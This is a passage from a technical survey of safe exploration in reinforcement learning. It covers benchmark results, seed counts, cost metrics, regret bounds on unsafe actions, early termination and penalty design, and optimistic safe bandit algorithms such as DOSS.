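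Some of this loss comes from the algorithms and not from the tasks. On the goal-reaching task at Level 2, FOCOPS had a reward of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6, while PPO had a reward of 30.0 at a cost of 97.3. PPO therefore missed a policy that was both safer and more than twice as rewarding. Some of the loss also comes from tuning. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, and a stricter limit raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward for pushing a block from 25 to 81, with the cost still at about 25. Plain PPO with the looser limit had a reward of 64.5 on that task, at a cost of 228. Low rewards for safe methods are therefore weak evidence that safety inherently requires giving up reward.

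### How many runs a comparison needs

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different results, because the initial network, the layouts and many of the actions are random. Researchers therefore repeat each run with different seeds, the starting values for the random numbers. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight Level 1 tasks to find out how many seeds are enough.

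With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval around the average final score had a margin of about 90% of that average on either side. The margin fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then shrank slowly. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On the arm task and the pushing task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

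Using only a few seeds is a particular problem for safety, where the rare bad run matters most. If one run in ten ends with a dangerous policy, an experiment with three seeds has a 73% chance of including no such run, and one with ten seeds still has a 35% chance. A handful of runs can therefore show that a method is usually unsafe, but not that it is reliably safe.

### What happens during training

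For four of the safe methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the cost exceeded the limit of 25 during training at Level 1. They averaged the excess over the whole of training, counting it as zero whenever the cost was below the limit, and divided the result by 25. A score of 0.5 therefore means an average excess of 12.5 per episode.

On the speed task, all four methods were safe by the end of training, but three of them broke the limit during it. P3O's violation score during training was above 1, which means its average excess was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS stayed within the limit but barely learned to run, earning a reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the pushing and circling tasks, every method had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. The impossibility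 theorems describe the same difficulty.

They did not publish this score for plain PPO. But its final cost was well above the limit on six of the eight tasks, so if that continued, its total violation would grow in proportion to time.

An agent can score zero and still accumulate a large cost during training. An episode of the goal-reaching task lasts 1,000 steps, so 500 million steps make 500,000 episodes. An agent whose cost was exactly 25 in each episode would score zero, with a combined cost of 12.5 million. At 0.008 seconds per step, the training also covers about 46 days of simulated driving, and few people would let a real robot learn this way near anything fragile.

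An agent can train on these tasks with zero violations if it gets help. Zhao, He and colleagues achieved this on Safety Gym in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with about 95% of the reward of leading safe methods. Their safeguard checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would lead towards a collision. To do so, it queries a simulator, or another model of the robot, that gives the next state for any action. The agent therefore doesn't have to try dangerous actions to learn their effects, which removes most of the exploration problem. Other methods that aim for safety during training include SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), which relies on a prior policy, and ActSafe, an active-exploration method that *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites.

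### When the limit is zero

A positive cost limit makes sense if the cost stands for wear or battery use, but Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that no positive limit is acceptable if it stands for hitting a person. They set the cost tolerance to zero and compared 11 methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each for 20 million steps with five seeds. Their main safety measure was the share of episodes with no violations.

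Their own method, SB-TRPO, changes how each policy update balances safety and reward. Both SB-TRPO and an older method, CPO, limit how much each update can change the policy. When the policy exceeds the cost limit, CPO uses the whole allowed change to reduce cost, and with a cost limit of zero it often produces a fairly safe robot that achieves nothing. SB-TRPO calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the allowed change, requires only a fixed fraction of it (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward.

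SB-TRPO avoided all violations in at least 98% of episodes on one circling task and two speed tasks. The other four tasks were harder. The table also shows which method had the highest share of violation-free episodes on each.

| Task | SB-TRPO, violation-free episodes | SB-TRPO, average cost | Highest share for any method | Reward of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, pushing | 79% | 8 | 84% | −0.57 |
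| Car, pushing | 71% | 14 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 68% | 18 | 88% | −2.5 |
| Car, reaching goals | 66% | 18 | 89% | −2.1 |

All the methods with the highest shares had negative rewards, so they were safest partly because they made no progress. SB-TRPO had positive rewards on all four tasks.

SB-TRPO's average cost was below 25 on every task in the table, so it would count as safe by the usual standard. Yet on the two goal-reaching tasks, about a third of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes must have averaged a cost of more than 50. A policy can therefore easily meet a limit of 25 while falling far short of a limit of zero.

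Wagner and colleagues suspect that the remaining violations arise partly because, in all the methods, costs are sparse and the agent's estimates of them are noisy. That seems plausible, because a safer agent sees fewer violations and so has less to learn from. They also tried a limit of 15 for the other methods, which used the allowance on the easier tasks and became much less safe there without earning much more reward.

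Even this strict test applies only to the learned policy. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or another setting where violations do no harm, and they leave safe exploration out of scope.

### What an average cost hides

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, CPO had an average final cost of 42.6 on a Safety-Gymnasium goal-reaching task. The worst half of its test episodes averaged 85.2, so the other half must have had no cost. A policy with a cost of about 43 in every episode would have the same average but a different sort of risk.

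The timing of violations within an episode matters too. A robot that briefly touches the edge of a forbidden area many times may have the same total cost as one that stays deep inside it. The paper proposes a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to tell them apart. EMCC divides the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode by the episode's length. It takes the largest value in each batch of episodes and averages these over one third of training, so early and late exploration get separate scores. A version for rare dangers averages only the worst batches.

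The paper compares CPO with WCSAC, which focuses on the worst half of outcomes. It tests both on a small task where the agent must go around a forbidden disc. On the hardest version of the task, both methods had an average cost of 0.11 per step over training. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, or 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row in a full 50-step episode.

EMCC is hard to compare across batch sizes, because the largest value among many episodes tends to be higher than the value for a single one. CPO's batches had ten episodes and WCSAC's had one, so the true difference between them is probably larger than the reported one. In some of the paper's other comparisons, this bias exaggerates the difference. EMCC can also be low for an unsafe agent. TRPO-Lagrangian took the shortest way through the forbidden area and had low EMCC late in training, although its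 final cost was 9, above the limit of 5. A single fatal step in a 1,000-step episode would add only 0.001 to EMCC.

Short episodes can also make an agent look safer than it is. In one task, a one-legged hopping robot must stay under a speed limit, and the episode ends when it falls over. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than a rival method, but its episodes were also much shorter, so the robot had less time to exceed the limit.

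### Why these tasks may be forgiving

Several features of these benchmarks could make safe exploration easier than it would be elsewhere:

- The environment resets after every episode, whatever the robot did in the last one. Nothing it breaks stays broken, so an agent can learn from a disaster and try again hundreds of thousands of times. No trap can last longer than an episode.
- Costs are bounded and sometimes graded. In Safety Gym a step costs at most 1, however hard the collision. Some CRAX hazards cost almost nothing at the edge and more towards the centre, so the agent gets a cheap warning. On the walker's path, stepping halfway in costs a quarter as much as stepping on the centre.
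- The agent can see the hazards. Safety Gym's robots have a separate distance sensor for each kind of object, so the agent does not have to work out what a hazard looks like.
- Rewards are dense, meaning that the agent earns something for each bit of progress towards the goal. It has less need to wander into unknown places to find out what the task is.
- The limits are lenient. With yes-or-no costs and episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 allows a violation in one step out of 40.

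Only the last three features are easy to vary without rebuilding the tasks, and CRAX has results on two of them. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15, it lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the limit to 35. When they replaced the agent's sensor readings with small camera images, no method, including plain PPO, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, and the limit became harder to meet on the other three. This fits the idea that visible hazards help, but the images also made it harder for the agent to see the goal and its own position, so the test does not isolate the effect of hazard visibility.

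Other design choices make the benchmarks harder. The agents start with no knowledge, and the designers chose tasks in which reward and safety conflict. Tomilin and colleagues set the difficulty so that most existing methods could learn a reasonable policy at Level 1 and would have plenty of room to improve at Level 3. The percentages in their results are therefore good for comparing methods, but they don't measure what share of real problems is easy.

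### How much of "easy in practice" survives

The claim mostly fails for unmodified algorithms. PPO ended up safe in 3 of 24 cases on CRAX and in none of 26 on Safety-Gymnasium. Its three successes came on tasks where the limit hardly mattered.

The benchmarks support the claim much better for slightly modified algorithms if the standard is safety at convergence with a limit of 25. A fixed penalty was enough on most Level 1 tasks, and an adjustable one worked almost everywhere, though sometimes because the agent gave up on the task. With a limit of zero, none of the 11 methods was reliably safe on the harder navigation tasks. The benchmarks offer little support for the stronger claim that agents reach safe behaviour after only a few violations. Most published numbers exclude training, and CRAX's training scores show substantial violations on several tasks.

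These results don't contradict the theory. The Heaven or Hell argument depends on a mistake that can't be undone, and these environments reset. For small problems that reset, Liu and colleagues' bounds are mild when the final policy may slightly exceed the limit and much steeper when it may not. Those proofs don't cover robot tasks with neural networks, but the benchmark results follow the same pattern. Much of the apparent gap between theory and practice therefore comes from comparing impossibility theorems about irreversible harm with tests in which all harm is reversible.

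## When does an algorithm that ignores safety become safe by itself?

The strongest version of the claim that safe exploration is easy is that unmodified algorithms, which learn only from reward, become safe by themselves. Most of the benchmark results go against this. But such an algorithm has to become safe if unsafe actions also earn clearly less reward, and the same condition limits how many unsafe actions it takes along the way.

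### Counting unsafe plays by the reward they lose

Suppose that every unsafe arm of a bandit pays, on average, at least D less than the best arm. (D is a loss of reward here, not the diameter of an MDP.) Each unsafe play then adds at least D to the regret, and no other play can reduce it. After N unsafe plays the regret is at least N × D, so

*number of unsafe plays ≤ regret / D*

If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so does its number of unsafe plays. This holds for any algorithm and requires no information about costs.

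In the three-arm example with C's reward lowered to 0.2, the best arm is B with a reward of 0.7, so D is 0.5. The classic version of UCB uses a margin of √(2·ln t/n) in round t. Its standard bound on the expected number of plays of an arm with gap Δ is 8·ln(T)/Δ² + 1 + π²/3, or about 300 plays of C in 10,000 rounds. The wider margin that Chen, Chi and colleagues use gives about 665 with δ = 0.1. At 0.5 each, the 300 plays lose about 150 in reward. Dividing the bound on total regret by D gives a looser limit of about 1,040 plays, because the total includes reward lost on the safe arm A.

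If the cost is the chance of an injury, 300 plays of C injure about 90 people, while 300 plays of B would injure 24. The bound on plays of C grows slowly with the number of rounds and is about 446 for a million rounds. The true count is probably lower, because C stops looking best once its margin shrinks to roughly the size of the gap, which takes about 74 plays in the 10,000-round case.

The result depends heavily on D. If C's reward is 0.6, the bound rises to about 7,400 plays in 10,000 rounds, and at 0.65 it exceeds the number of rounds. The severity of the harm doesn't affect UCB's choices, so it plays C equally often whether C's cost is 0.11 or 0.99.

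The same division works for algorithms that also observe costs. Müller and colleagues use it to show that if the total excess over the limit grows slowly, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than any fixed amount goes to zero.

### Mistakes must be recoverable

The inequality is only useful if the regret is small, and the usual regret bounds assume that no single mistake loses too much reward. In a bandit, bounded expected rewards are enough to ensure this. In an MDP, the bounds also rely on resets or on the agent always being able to recover from a mistake.

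Suppose instead that the first play of C breaks the machine, so that every later round pays 0. UCB plays C within the first three rounds and then loses 0.7 in each remaining round, or about 7,000 in total. The inequality still holds, but it now allows 14,000 unsafe plays in a run of 10,000 rounds. The count of unsafe plays is also misleading, because the agent's single unsafe play looks like an almost perfect record. This is the same problem as in Heaven or Hell.

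Unbounded harm causes a similar problem even if the agent can continue afterwards. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that sees an input in each round and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy works well on familiar inputs, but its losses may grow in proportion to how unfamiliar the input is. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance from familiar inputs infinite, there is a reward function for which every algorithm that always follows the policy in the first round has infinite expected regret. The proof also covers algorithms that follow the policy in the first round with some fixed probability, or that abstain for a fixed number of rounds first.

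People often arrange for their mistakes to be recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a model helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and tries out the controls while staying low enough that switching off the engine is still safe. A driver who wants to learn to handle snow first goes slowly to a wide open space. Both learners can then experiment quite freely. A designer can set up similar conditions for a reward-only algorithm, but the algorithm won't seek them out, because its objective doesn't favour safe places to learn.

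### Reward must already penalise harm

With C's original reward of 0.9, the unsafe arm is also the best arm. Each safe play then adds at least 0.2 to the regret, so an algorithm with low regret has to play C most of the time, and a better learner would do more harm by playing it even more. UCB's bound limits A and B to about 2,310 plays together in 10,000 rounds, so on average UCB plays C at least 7,690 times.

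*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) contains an MDP version of this problem, in which one action always leads to an unsafe state with a higher reward than the alternatives. An algorithm that ignores the constraint can have very low regret in this MDP while repeatedly visiting the unsafe state. The benchmark tasks that reward running fast and add a cost for speeding are similar.

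*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls a constraint loose if the policy with the highest reward already satisfies it, and tight if it doesn't. "Don't fall over" is usually a loose constraint for a robot that earns reward by walking. Avoiding lava that lies between a robot and its goal is a tight constraint, since the robot would otherwise go straight across. A loose constraint is not quite enough for the inequality, however. If some unsafe policy earns almost as much as the best one, D is tiny and the agent may take a very long time to stop using that policy.

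A designer can make a tight constraint loose by putting a penalty for harm in the reward. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020), in *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, worked out how large the penalty must be for a controller that plans with a learned model. Before each episode, the controller draws the model's unknown parameters at random from their current probability distribution. If an episode has T steps and each reward lies between −c and c, the total reward of an episode that breaks the safety limit can be at most 2Tc higher than that of one that doesn't.

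The controller therefore plans to stay a margin δ inside the limit and is penalised for entering the margin, at a rate of at least (2Tc + D)/δ. An episode that crosses the limit passes through the whole margin, so it incurs a penalty of at least 2Tc + D and ends up at least D worse than the best episode. This gives the same inequality with episodes in place of plays. With 50 steps, rewards of at most 1, a margin of 0.1 and D set to 1, the penalty rate must be at least 1,010.

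Wabersich and Zeilinger's regret bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the share of unsafe episodes goes to zero. The result requires that the controller, if given the true model, would stay inside the margin on average. Early episodes can still be unsafe. In a simulated drone search, this controller broke the limits more in its first episodes than one that always used its best estimate of the model.

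*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show that a penalty works poorly when the designer wants to allow some risk. An agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or take an action that earns a reward and then leads to failure. It always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10, never takes it if the penalty is above 10, and is indifferent between all policies at exactly 10. The best policy within the allowed risk takes the risky action one time in ten, but no fixed penalty makes the agent prefer that policy to all others. This may partly explain why the fixed penalty on CRAX pushed costs far below the limit on some tasks and left them above it on others.

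### Is random exploration safe on average?

Recoverability also matters in a dispute about random exploration. Many simple algorithms usually follow their current policy but pick a random action in a small share ε of steps. One side argues that this is fairly easy to make safe. If the policy would be safe without the random actions, the agent is safe on average as long as the environment is safe, and making the environment safe is a standard engineering problem. This side considers an agent that has *learned* how to explore the difficult case, because nobody can cleanly separate its exploration from the rest of its behaviour.

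The reply is that safe exploration usually means avoiding serious mistakes, even accidental ones, and a random action can still land the agent in a trap. The person who first made the argument accepted this usual meaning but maintained that random exploration is safe on average in a safe environment. Their main worry was what a learned policy might be exploring *for*, which is a different problem from accidents.

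Both sides are right, but about different environments. Suppose ε is 0.1 and one random action in 1,000 causes a serious accident. The agent then has one accident every 10,000 steps on average, which may be acceptable if it can recover each time. But if the accident is a trap, the agent's chance of avoiding it for 50,000 steps is about one in 150.

Even where mistakes are recoverable, the argument for random exploration has two weaknesses. First, an agent with a fixed ε never stops making random mistakes. In the three-arm example with C's reward at 0.2, an agent with ε at 0.1 plays C at random about 333 times in 10,000 rounds, close to UCB's limit of 300. In a million rounds, it does so about 33,000 times, while UCB's limit rises only to 446.

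The other weakness is that the danger of a random action depends on where the policy has taken the agent. A car driving along the edge of a cliff may be safe until it makes one random turn, but the same turn would do no harm in an empty car park. So it isn't enough to check the policy and the environment separately.

### What an agent loses when an episode ends

In an MDP, an action can reduce the agent's reward long after the agent takes it. Theorists therefore define an action's gap as the reward the agent loses by taking that action once and then acting optimally. A policy's expected shortfall in an episode equals the expected sum of the gaps of its actions, so if every unsafe action has a gap of at least D, the expected number of unsafe actions is again at most the regret divided by D.

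Designers of simulated walking tasks often create such gaps by ending the episode when the robot falls. A robot that earns 1 per step in a 1,000-step episode loses about 800 if it falls at step 200, but only 10 if it falls at step 990. The algorithm can be unmodified, since a fall affects it only by stopping the reward. However, the designers had to define a fall in the simulator, so they have built information about safety into the environment.

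*DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to perform physical skills, used early termination partly to discourage falling. Without it, most of the data from early in training would also have shown characters struggling on the ground.

Sun and colleagues turned early termination into a general method. They end the episode as soon as its total cost exceeds the limit and give the agent a final reward r. They prove that in deterministic environments, if r is low enough, the best policy under early termination is also the best policy in the original constrained problem. This is because a policy that respects the limit never triggers termination and so gets the same reward in both problems, while a low enough r makes every policy that breaks the limit worse than the best safe one.

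An ordinary algorithm can then solve the constrained problem, and the inequality limits how often it fails while learning. Sun and colleagues cite a result for deterministic environments with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, in which some algorithm keeps its total regret below 2HSA however long it runs. If every failed episode earns at least H/2 less than the best one, the agent can fail at most 4SA times in total. With 100 states and four actions, that limit is 1,600 failures, which is acceptable in a simulator but not if each failure breaks a robot.

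### When termination teaches avoidance

Termination deters an agent only if the agent would lose reward by it. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every move has a reward of −1. The goal is two moves away, and an unsafe state that also ends the episode is one move away. An agent that maximises reward goes to the unsafe state, because its total reward is then −1 instead of −2. It prefers the goal only if entering the unsafe state has a reward below −2.

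*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same effect when an agent had to balance a pendulum and received only negative rewards. Early termination created an incentive to let the pendulum fall, since this stopped the negative rewards. An "alive bonus", a fixed reward for every step without failure, largely solved the problem, and so did a penalty on the last step.

In practice, the last step of a failed episode often carries little or no penalty. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated cheetah gets a penalty of 1 on that step, but a four-legged robot called Go1 gets a reward of 0. Another robot, Ant, still gets its usual bonus of 1, minus small deductions for movement and contact. Go1 and Ant therefore learn to avoid falls almost entirely because of the future reward they would lose.

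That loss may be too small to deter the agent if taking a risk earns enough reward. Suppose a shortcut past a hazard adds 5 to the reward but has a 1% chance of ending an episode in which the agent would otherwise earn another 300. The expected loss is 3, so the agent takes the shortcut. It avoids a risk only if the gain is less than the chance of failure multiplied by the sum of the reward it would lose and any penalty.

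Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw what looks like this behaviour in a Safety Gym task they changed so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They trained TRPO, a standard reward-only algorithm, with ten seeds, and it earned high rewards but kept colliding. Its episodes were short, which suggests that it learned to collect reward quickly rather than avoid collisions. Two methods designed for safety, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, did about as badly with a cost limit of zero.

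The researchers then replaced the −1 with a larger penalty, which the agent updated during training from the highest and lowest values it had estimated so far. TRPO crashed far less often, though it also earned less reward. The penalty was the main thing that changed, so plain TRPO was probably unsafe because the −1 penalty was too small.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also derive a penalty that is large enough whatever the task's other rewards are. It equals the range of possible rewards per step, multiplied by the longest expected episode and divided by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect whether it ends up somewhere unsafe. If rewards range from 0 to 1, episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the environment is deterministic, the penalty is 1,000. This is a worst-case figure and a much smaller penalty will often do, but it is 1,000 times the size of the −1. Very large penalties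 can also slow learning, as they did in a small grid world with lava.

A failure also deters the agent less when it comes long after the mistake that caused it, because most algorithms discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, such as 0.99, for each step of delay. A car going too fast on ice, for example, may be certain to crash many steps before it hits anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares a safe action with one that makes failure inevitable within k steps. In the worst case, the agent that takes the unsafe action gets the highest possible reward at each step until it fails, while the safe agent gets the lowest possible reward forever.

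If failure ends the episode with no further reward, the safe action is certain to look better when the lowest reward is more than (1 − γ^k) times the highest, where k is the most steps failure can take. With γ at 0.99, the lowest reward has to be more than about 10% of the highest if failure comes within 10 steps, and more than about 63% if it can take 100. An alive bonus helps because it raises the lowest reward relative to the highest.

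If the lowest reward is too low, the designer has to add a penalty for failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty always exists in deterministic systems if there is a limit on how long a doomed agent can go before it fails. But the penalty they derive grows exponentially with the ratio of that limit to the agent's horizon, which is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99. If the limit is eight horizons, the exponential factor is about 3,000. Termination should therefore work best for failures that happen soon after the action that causes them, as most falls do.

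Finally, termination can hinder learning the task. Sun and colleagues tested several methods in a maze with lava, where the agent always started in the centre. TD3, another standard algorithm, succeeded in only two of ten runs on each of the easy and hard versions. When they added a network that summarises the agent's recent steps, it succeeded in all ten runs on the easy version and eight on the hard one. They explain that an agent whose episodes end at the lava sees only a small part of the maze, so it has to generalise well from limited experience. On three walking tasks, however, both versions of TD3 learned to walk only with termination.

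*CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, relaxes the rule that every violation ends the episode. Under that rule, a robot that has strayed into an unsafe region never learns how to get out. CaT instead makes the probability of termination proportional to the size of the violation, so a small violation reduces the robot's expected future reward only slightly. The robot can then explore a little beyond the limit and still has an incentive to return. *SoloParkour* (2024) takes the same approach to hard constraints, except that a large enough violation always ends the episode. For softer constraints, it raises the maximum probability of termination during training, so that the robot can discover agile movements first. This schedule makes sense in a simulator, where early violations do no damage, but much less on a real robot.

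## When do a few trials of risky actions suffice?

Arm C has a reward of 0.9, so any algorithm that uses only reward keeps playing it. An algorithm that also records costs can learn to avoid C, but only after playing it enough times to gather good evidence that it is unsafe. The number of plays needed depends mainly on how far C's cost exceeds the limit.

### Optimism about reward and about safety

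The three-arm example uses the safe-bandit setting of Chen and colleagues, who studied a simple algorithm of this kind. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm's mean reward and another for its mean cost. An arm is eligible as long as the lower end of its cost interval is no higher than the limit, so the arm might still be safe. The algorithm plays the eligible arm whose reward interval has the highest upper end. This is called *doubly optimistic* play because it uses the best plausible value for both reward and cost. At least one arm has to be safe, but the algorithm doesn't need to know which.

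In the example, all three arms are eligible at first. C soon has the most promising reward, so the algorithm plays it often, and each play narrows C's cost interval. Suppose the margin is √(2·ln t/n) after n plays, as in classic UCB. C's average cost is then almost always within that margin of 0.30, so the lower end of its interval is at least 0.30 minus twice the margin. Once the margin falls below 0.10, the lower end is above the limit and C becomes ineligible. This takes about 8·ln(T)/0.20² plays, or roughly 1,850 in 10,000 rounds. Reward-only UCB plays C at least 7,690 times in the same period.

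A typical run needs fewer plays. If C's observed average cost is close to 0.30, C is eliminated once the margin is below 0.20, after about 460 plays. That is still a lot if the cost is the chance of an injury, since 460 plays of C would injure about 138 people, compared with about 37 for B.

Chen and colleagues use a sharper interval based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily two probabilities can be told apart from data. The interval is narrower for costs near 0 or 1, where yes-or-no outcomes vary less. With it, C typically drops out after about 100 plays in 10,000 rounds. They also tried versions that choose arms by random draws from a Bayesian belief, which tended to do better in simulations.

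B almost always stays eligible, because the lower end of its cost interval lies below its true cost, which is below the limit. The algorithm therefore never has to prove that B is safe. B's slack is only 0.02, so a proof would take more than 50,000 plays with the simple interval. Pessimistic algorithms need this proof because they play only what they have proved safe.

### The inverse square of the gap

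The *cost gap* of an unsafe arm is the amount by which its mean cost exceeds the limit. The number of plays needed to rule the arm out grows with the inverse square of this gap, so halving the gap quadruples the plays needed. The table shows the bounds for different versions of C, computed with the simple interval. "None" means the bound exceeds the number of rounds.

| Mean cost of C | Cost gap | Most plays in 10,000 rounds | Most plays in a million rounds | Most total excess in a million rounds |
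|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1,850 | 2,770 | 550 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 7,370 | 11,060 | 1,110 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | none | 44,200 | 2,210 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | none | none | 10,000 |

The algorithm plays an arm with a smaller gap more often, but each play does less harm. The total excess, which is the gap times the number of plays, rises at first as the gap shrinks, then falls once the gap is so small that the algorithm may play the arm in every round. The worst gap for T rounds is about √(8·ln(T)/T), which gives a total excess of about √(8T·ln T), or 10,500 in a million rounds. The average excess per round therefore goes to zero as T grows, even without any assumption about the gap. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of this form for K arms, with a regret that counts the larger of the lost reward and the excess cost in each round.

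If an arm is both unsafe and less rewarding than the best safe arm, the learner can rule it out for either reason, and the larger gap determines how soon. For example, if C's reward is 0.2, its reward gap of 0.5 limits it to about 300 plays, although its cost gap alone would allow 1,850. Arms with a high reward and a cost just above the limit take the longest to rule out.

Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, found a similar pattern for a learner that only has to identify the best safe arm and may sample unsafe arms freely. In one of their examples, an arm has almost as high a reward as the best safe arm, but the learner can easily rule it out because it is very unsafe. Another arm is barely over the safety limit, and the learner rules it out because its reward is low. Even though the learner may sample unsafe arms, their guarantee still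 allows the arm it finally chooses to exceed the limit by a small tolerance.

### A continuous range of doses

Many choices are made from a continuous range rather than a few separate arms, as when a doctor chooses a dose. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2022) studies actions with d continuous components, such as the doses of d drugs. The reward and each cost are weighted sums of the doses, with unknown weights. The safe region is then a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the learner does not know where some of the sides are. Trying one combination of doses also gives information about others.

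The DOSS algorithm estimates the weights from past results and keeps a confidence set of plausible values. A combination of doses is eligible if at least one plausible set of weights would make it safe. DOSS chooses the eligible combination with the highest plausible reward.

The basic guarantee depends on ρ(x), the largest possible difference between the plausible and true values for an action x. The best safe action almost always stays eligible, so when DOSS plays x, the plausible reward of x is at least the best safe action's true reward. The true reward of x is therefore at most ρ(x) below that of the best safe action. The plausible cost of x is within the limit, so its true cost exceeds the limit by at most ρ(x). Over T rounds, these differences add up to at most about d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which bounds both the total regret and the total violation.

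If the learner knows the safe region, optimistic algorithms do much better, with regret that grows only like log² T. This is because they always play a corner of the polytope, there are finitely many corners, and every wrong corner loses at least a fixed amount of reward. Gangrade and colleagues use an example with a single drug to prove that this regret bound need not hold when the region is unknown, even if every wrong corner is either clearly worse or clearly unsafe.

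The dose x is between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the cost is a·x, with a limit of 1/4. The unknown weight a is either (1+κ)/2 or (1−κ)/2 for some small κ. With κ = 0.01, the highest safe dose is therefore about 0.495 or about 0.505. Doses of 0 and 1 are easy to rule out, because a dose of 0 loses at least 0.4 in reward and the cost of a dose of 1 exceeds the limit by at least 1/8.

Distinguishing the two values of a is much harder. At any dose, the two expected costs differ by at most κ, and each observation has noise with variance 1, so the learner needs on the order of 1/κ² observations. If κ is 1/√T, T rounds are not enough to distinguish the values reliably. A dose above the midpoint between the two safe doses exceeds the limit by at least κ/4 if a has the larger value, and a dose below the midpoint loses at least κ/2 in reward if a has the smaller value. Every algorithm therefore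 has an expected regret or violation of at least √T/64 for one of the two values.

Gangrade and colleagues call this a *precision barrier*. It is much milder than the impossibility result for Heaven or Hell. Over a million rounds, √T/64 is about 16, and a dose just above the midpoint exceeds the limit by about 0.00025. The barrier comes from many tiny errors, so it matters mainly if a tiny excess can do serious harm.

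### Which way the errors fall

The barrier still allows an algorithm to keep either regret or violation small. Gangrade and colleagues prove that DOSS's regret is at most of order d²·log²(T)/Γ, while its total violation may still grow like √T. Γ measures how clearly the wrong corners differ from the right one. The proof requires a mild condition that excludes, for example, two identical constraints passing through the best safe action.

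In the proof, a corner is a point where d constraints hold exactly. DOSS can pick a wrong set of constraints only about d²·log²(T)/Γ² times. When it picks the right set, its optimistic estimates of the constraints lead it to choose an action at the corner or slightly outside the safe region. The reward there is at least as high as that of the best safe action, so DOSS's only errors in those rounds are safety violations.

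In the single-drug example, DOSS chooses the smaller of 1 and 1/4 divided by the lowest plausible value of a. This dose is almost certainly above the highest safe dose, so DOSS exceeds the limit in almost every round, by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√t. This still counts as vanishing violation, which shows how weak that standard can be.

Gangrade and colleagues also simulated a two-dimensional problem with a limit of 0.5 for 10,000 rounds. DOSS lost almost no reward in most runs, and its total violation averaged about 800, or 0.08 per round. A pessimistic method, which they gave a safe starting point, had no violations but lost more than 7,000 in reward.

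Safety is much easier to achieve if small violations are tolerated. If only rounds in which the cost exceeds the limit by more than ε count as violations, DOSS's total violation in those rounds is at most of order d²·log²(T)/ε. This bound holds for every ε at once, and DOSS doesn't need ε as an input. In the simulation, violations above 0.05 had almost stopped by round 5,000. A tolerance is reasonable when the limit is itself a rough estimate, as it often is in engineering. The barrier also disappears if there are only finitely many actions, or if the weights can take only finitely many values, for example because a compound either binds to a receptor or doesn't. With a small change to DOSS, total violation then grows only like log² T.

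The result also depends on how harm grows with the excess. If harm is proportional to the square of the excess, Gangrade and colleagues' argument limits the total harm to order log² T. If harm is proportional to the excess itself, the limit is of order √T. If every excess does the same harm regardless of its size, the argument gives no useful limit.

One practical obstacle was computing time. Choosing an action in DOSS is NP-hard in general, and the approximate version used in the simulations solves (2d)^(U+1) optimisation problems per round, where U is the number of unknown constraints. With ten drugs (d = 10) and three unknown constraints, it solves 160,000 per round.

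*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) largely removed this obstacle. Its algorithm, R-COLTS, adds random noise to the estimated weights and solves an ordinary linear program. It repeats this on the order of log T times in each round and plays the solution that looks most rewarding. The same random vector raises the estimated reward and loosens all the estimated constraints, because with independent noise each constraint would have a separate chance of excluding good actions. R-COLTS's bounds on regret and violation are both about √(d³T), only √d times DOSS's basic bounds. Like DOSS, it requires only that some safe action exists. Faster computation does not remove the precision barrier, which comes from a lack of information.

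### Dangers several steps away

In an MDP, a harmless action can lead to a state where harm is no longer avoidable. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* calls such states "potentially unsafe" and finds them by working backwards from the states whose cost exceeds the limit. At each earlier step, it adds any state in which every action has some chance of leading to a state already in the set. For example, a driver approaching a bend too fast is in a potentially unsafe state before the car leaves the road.

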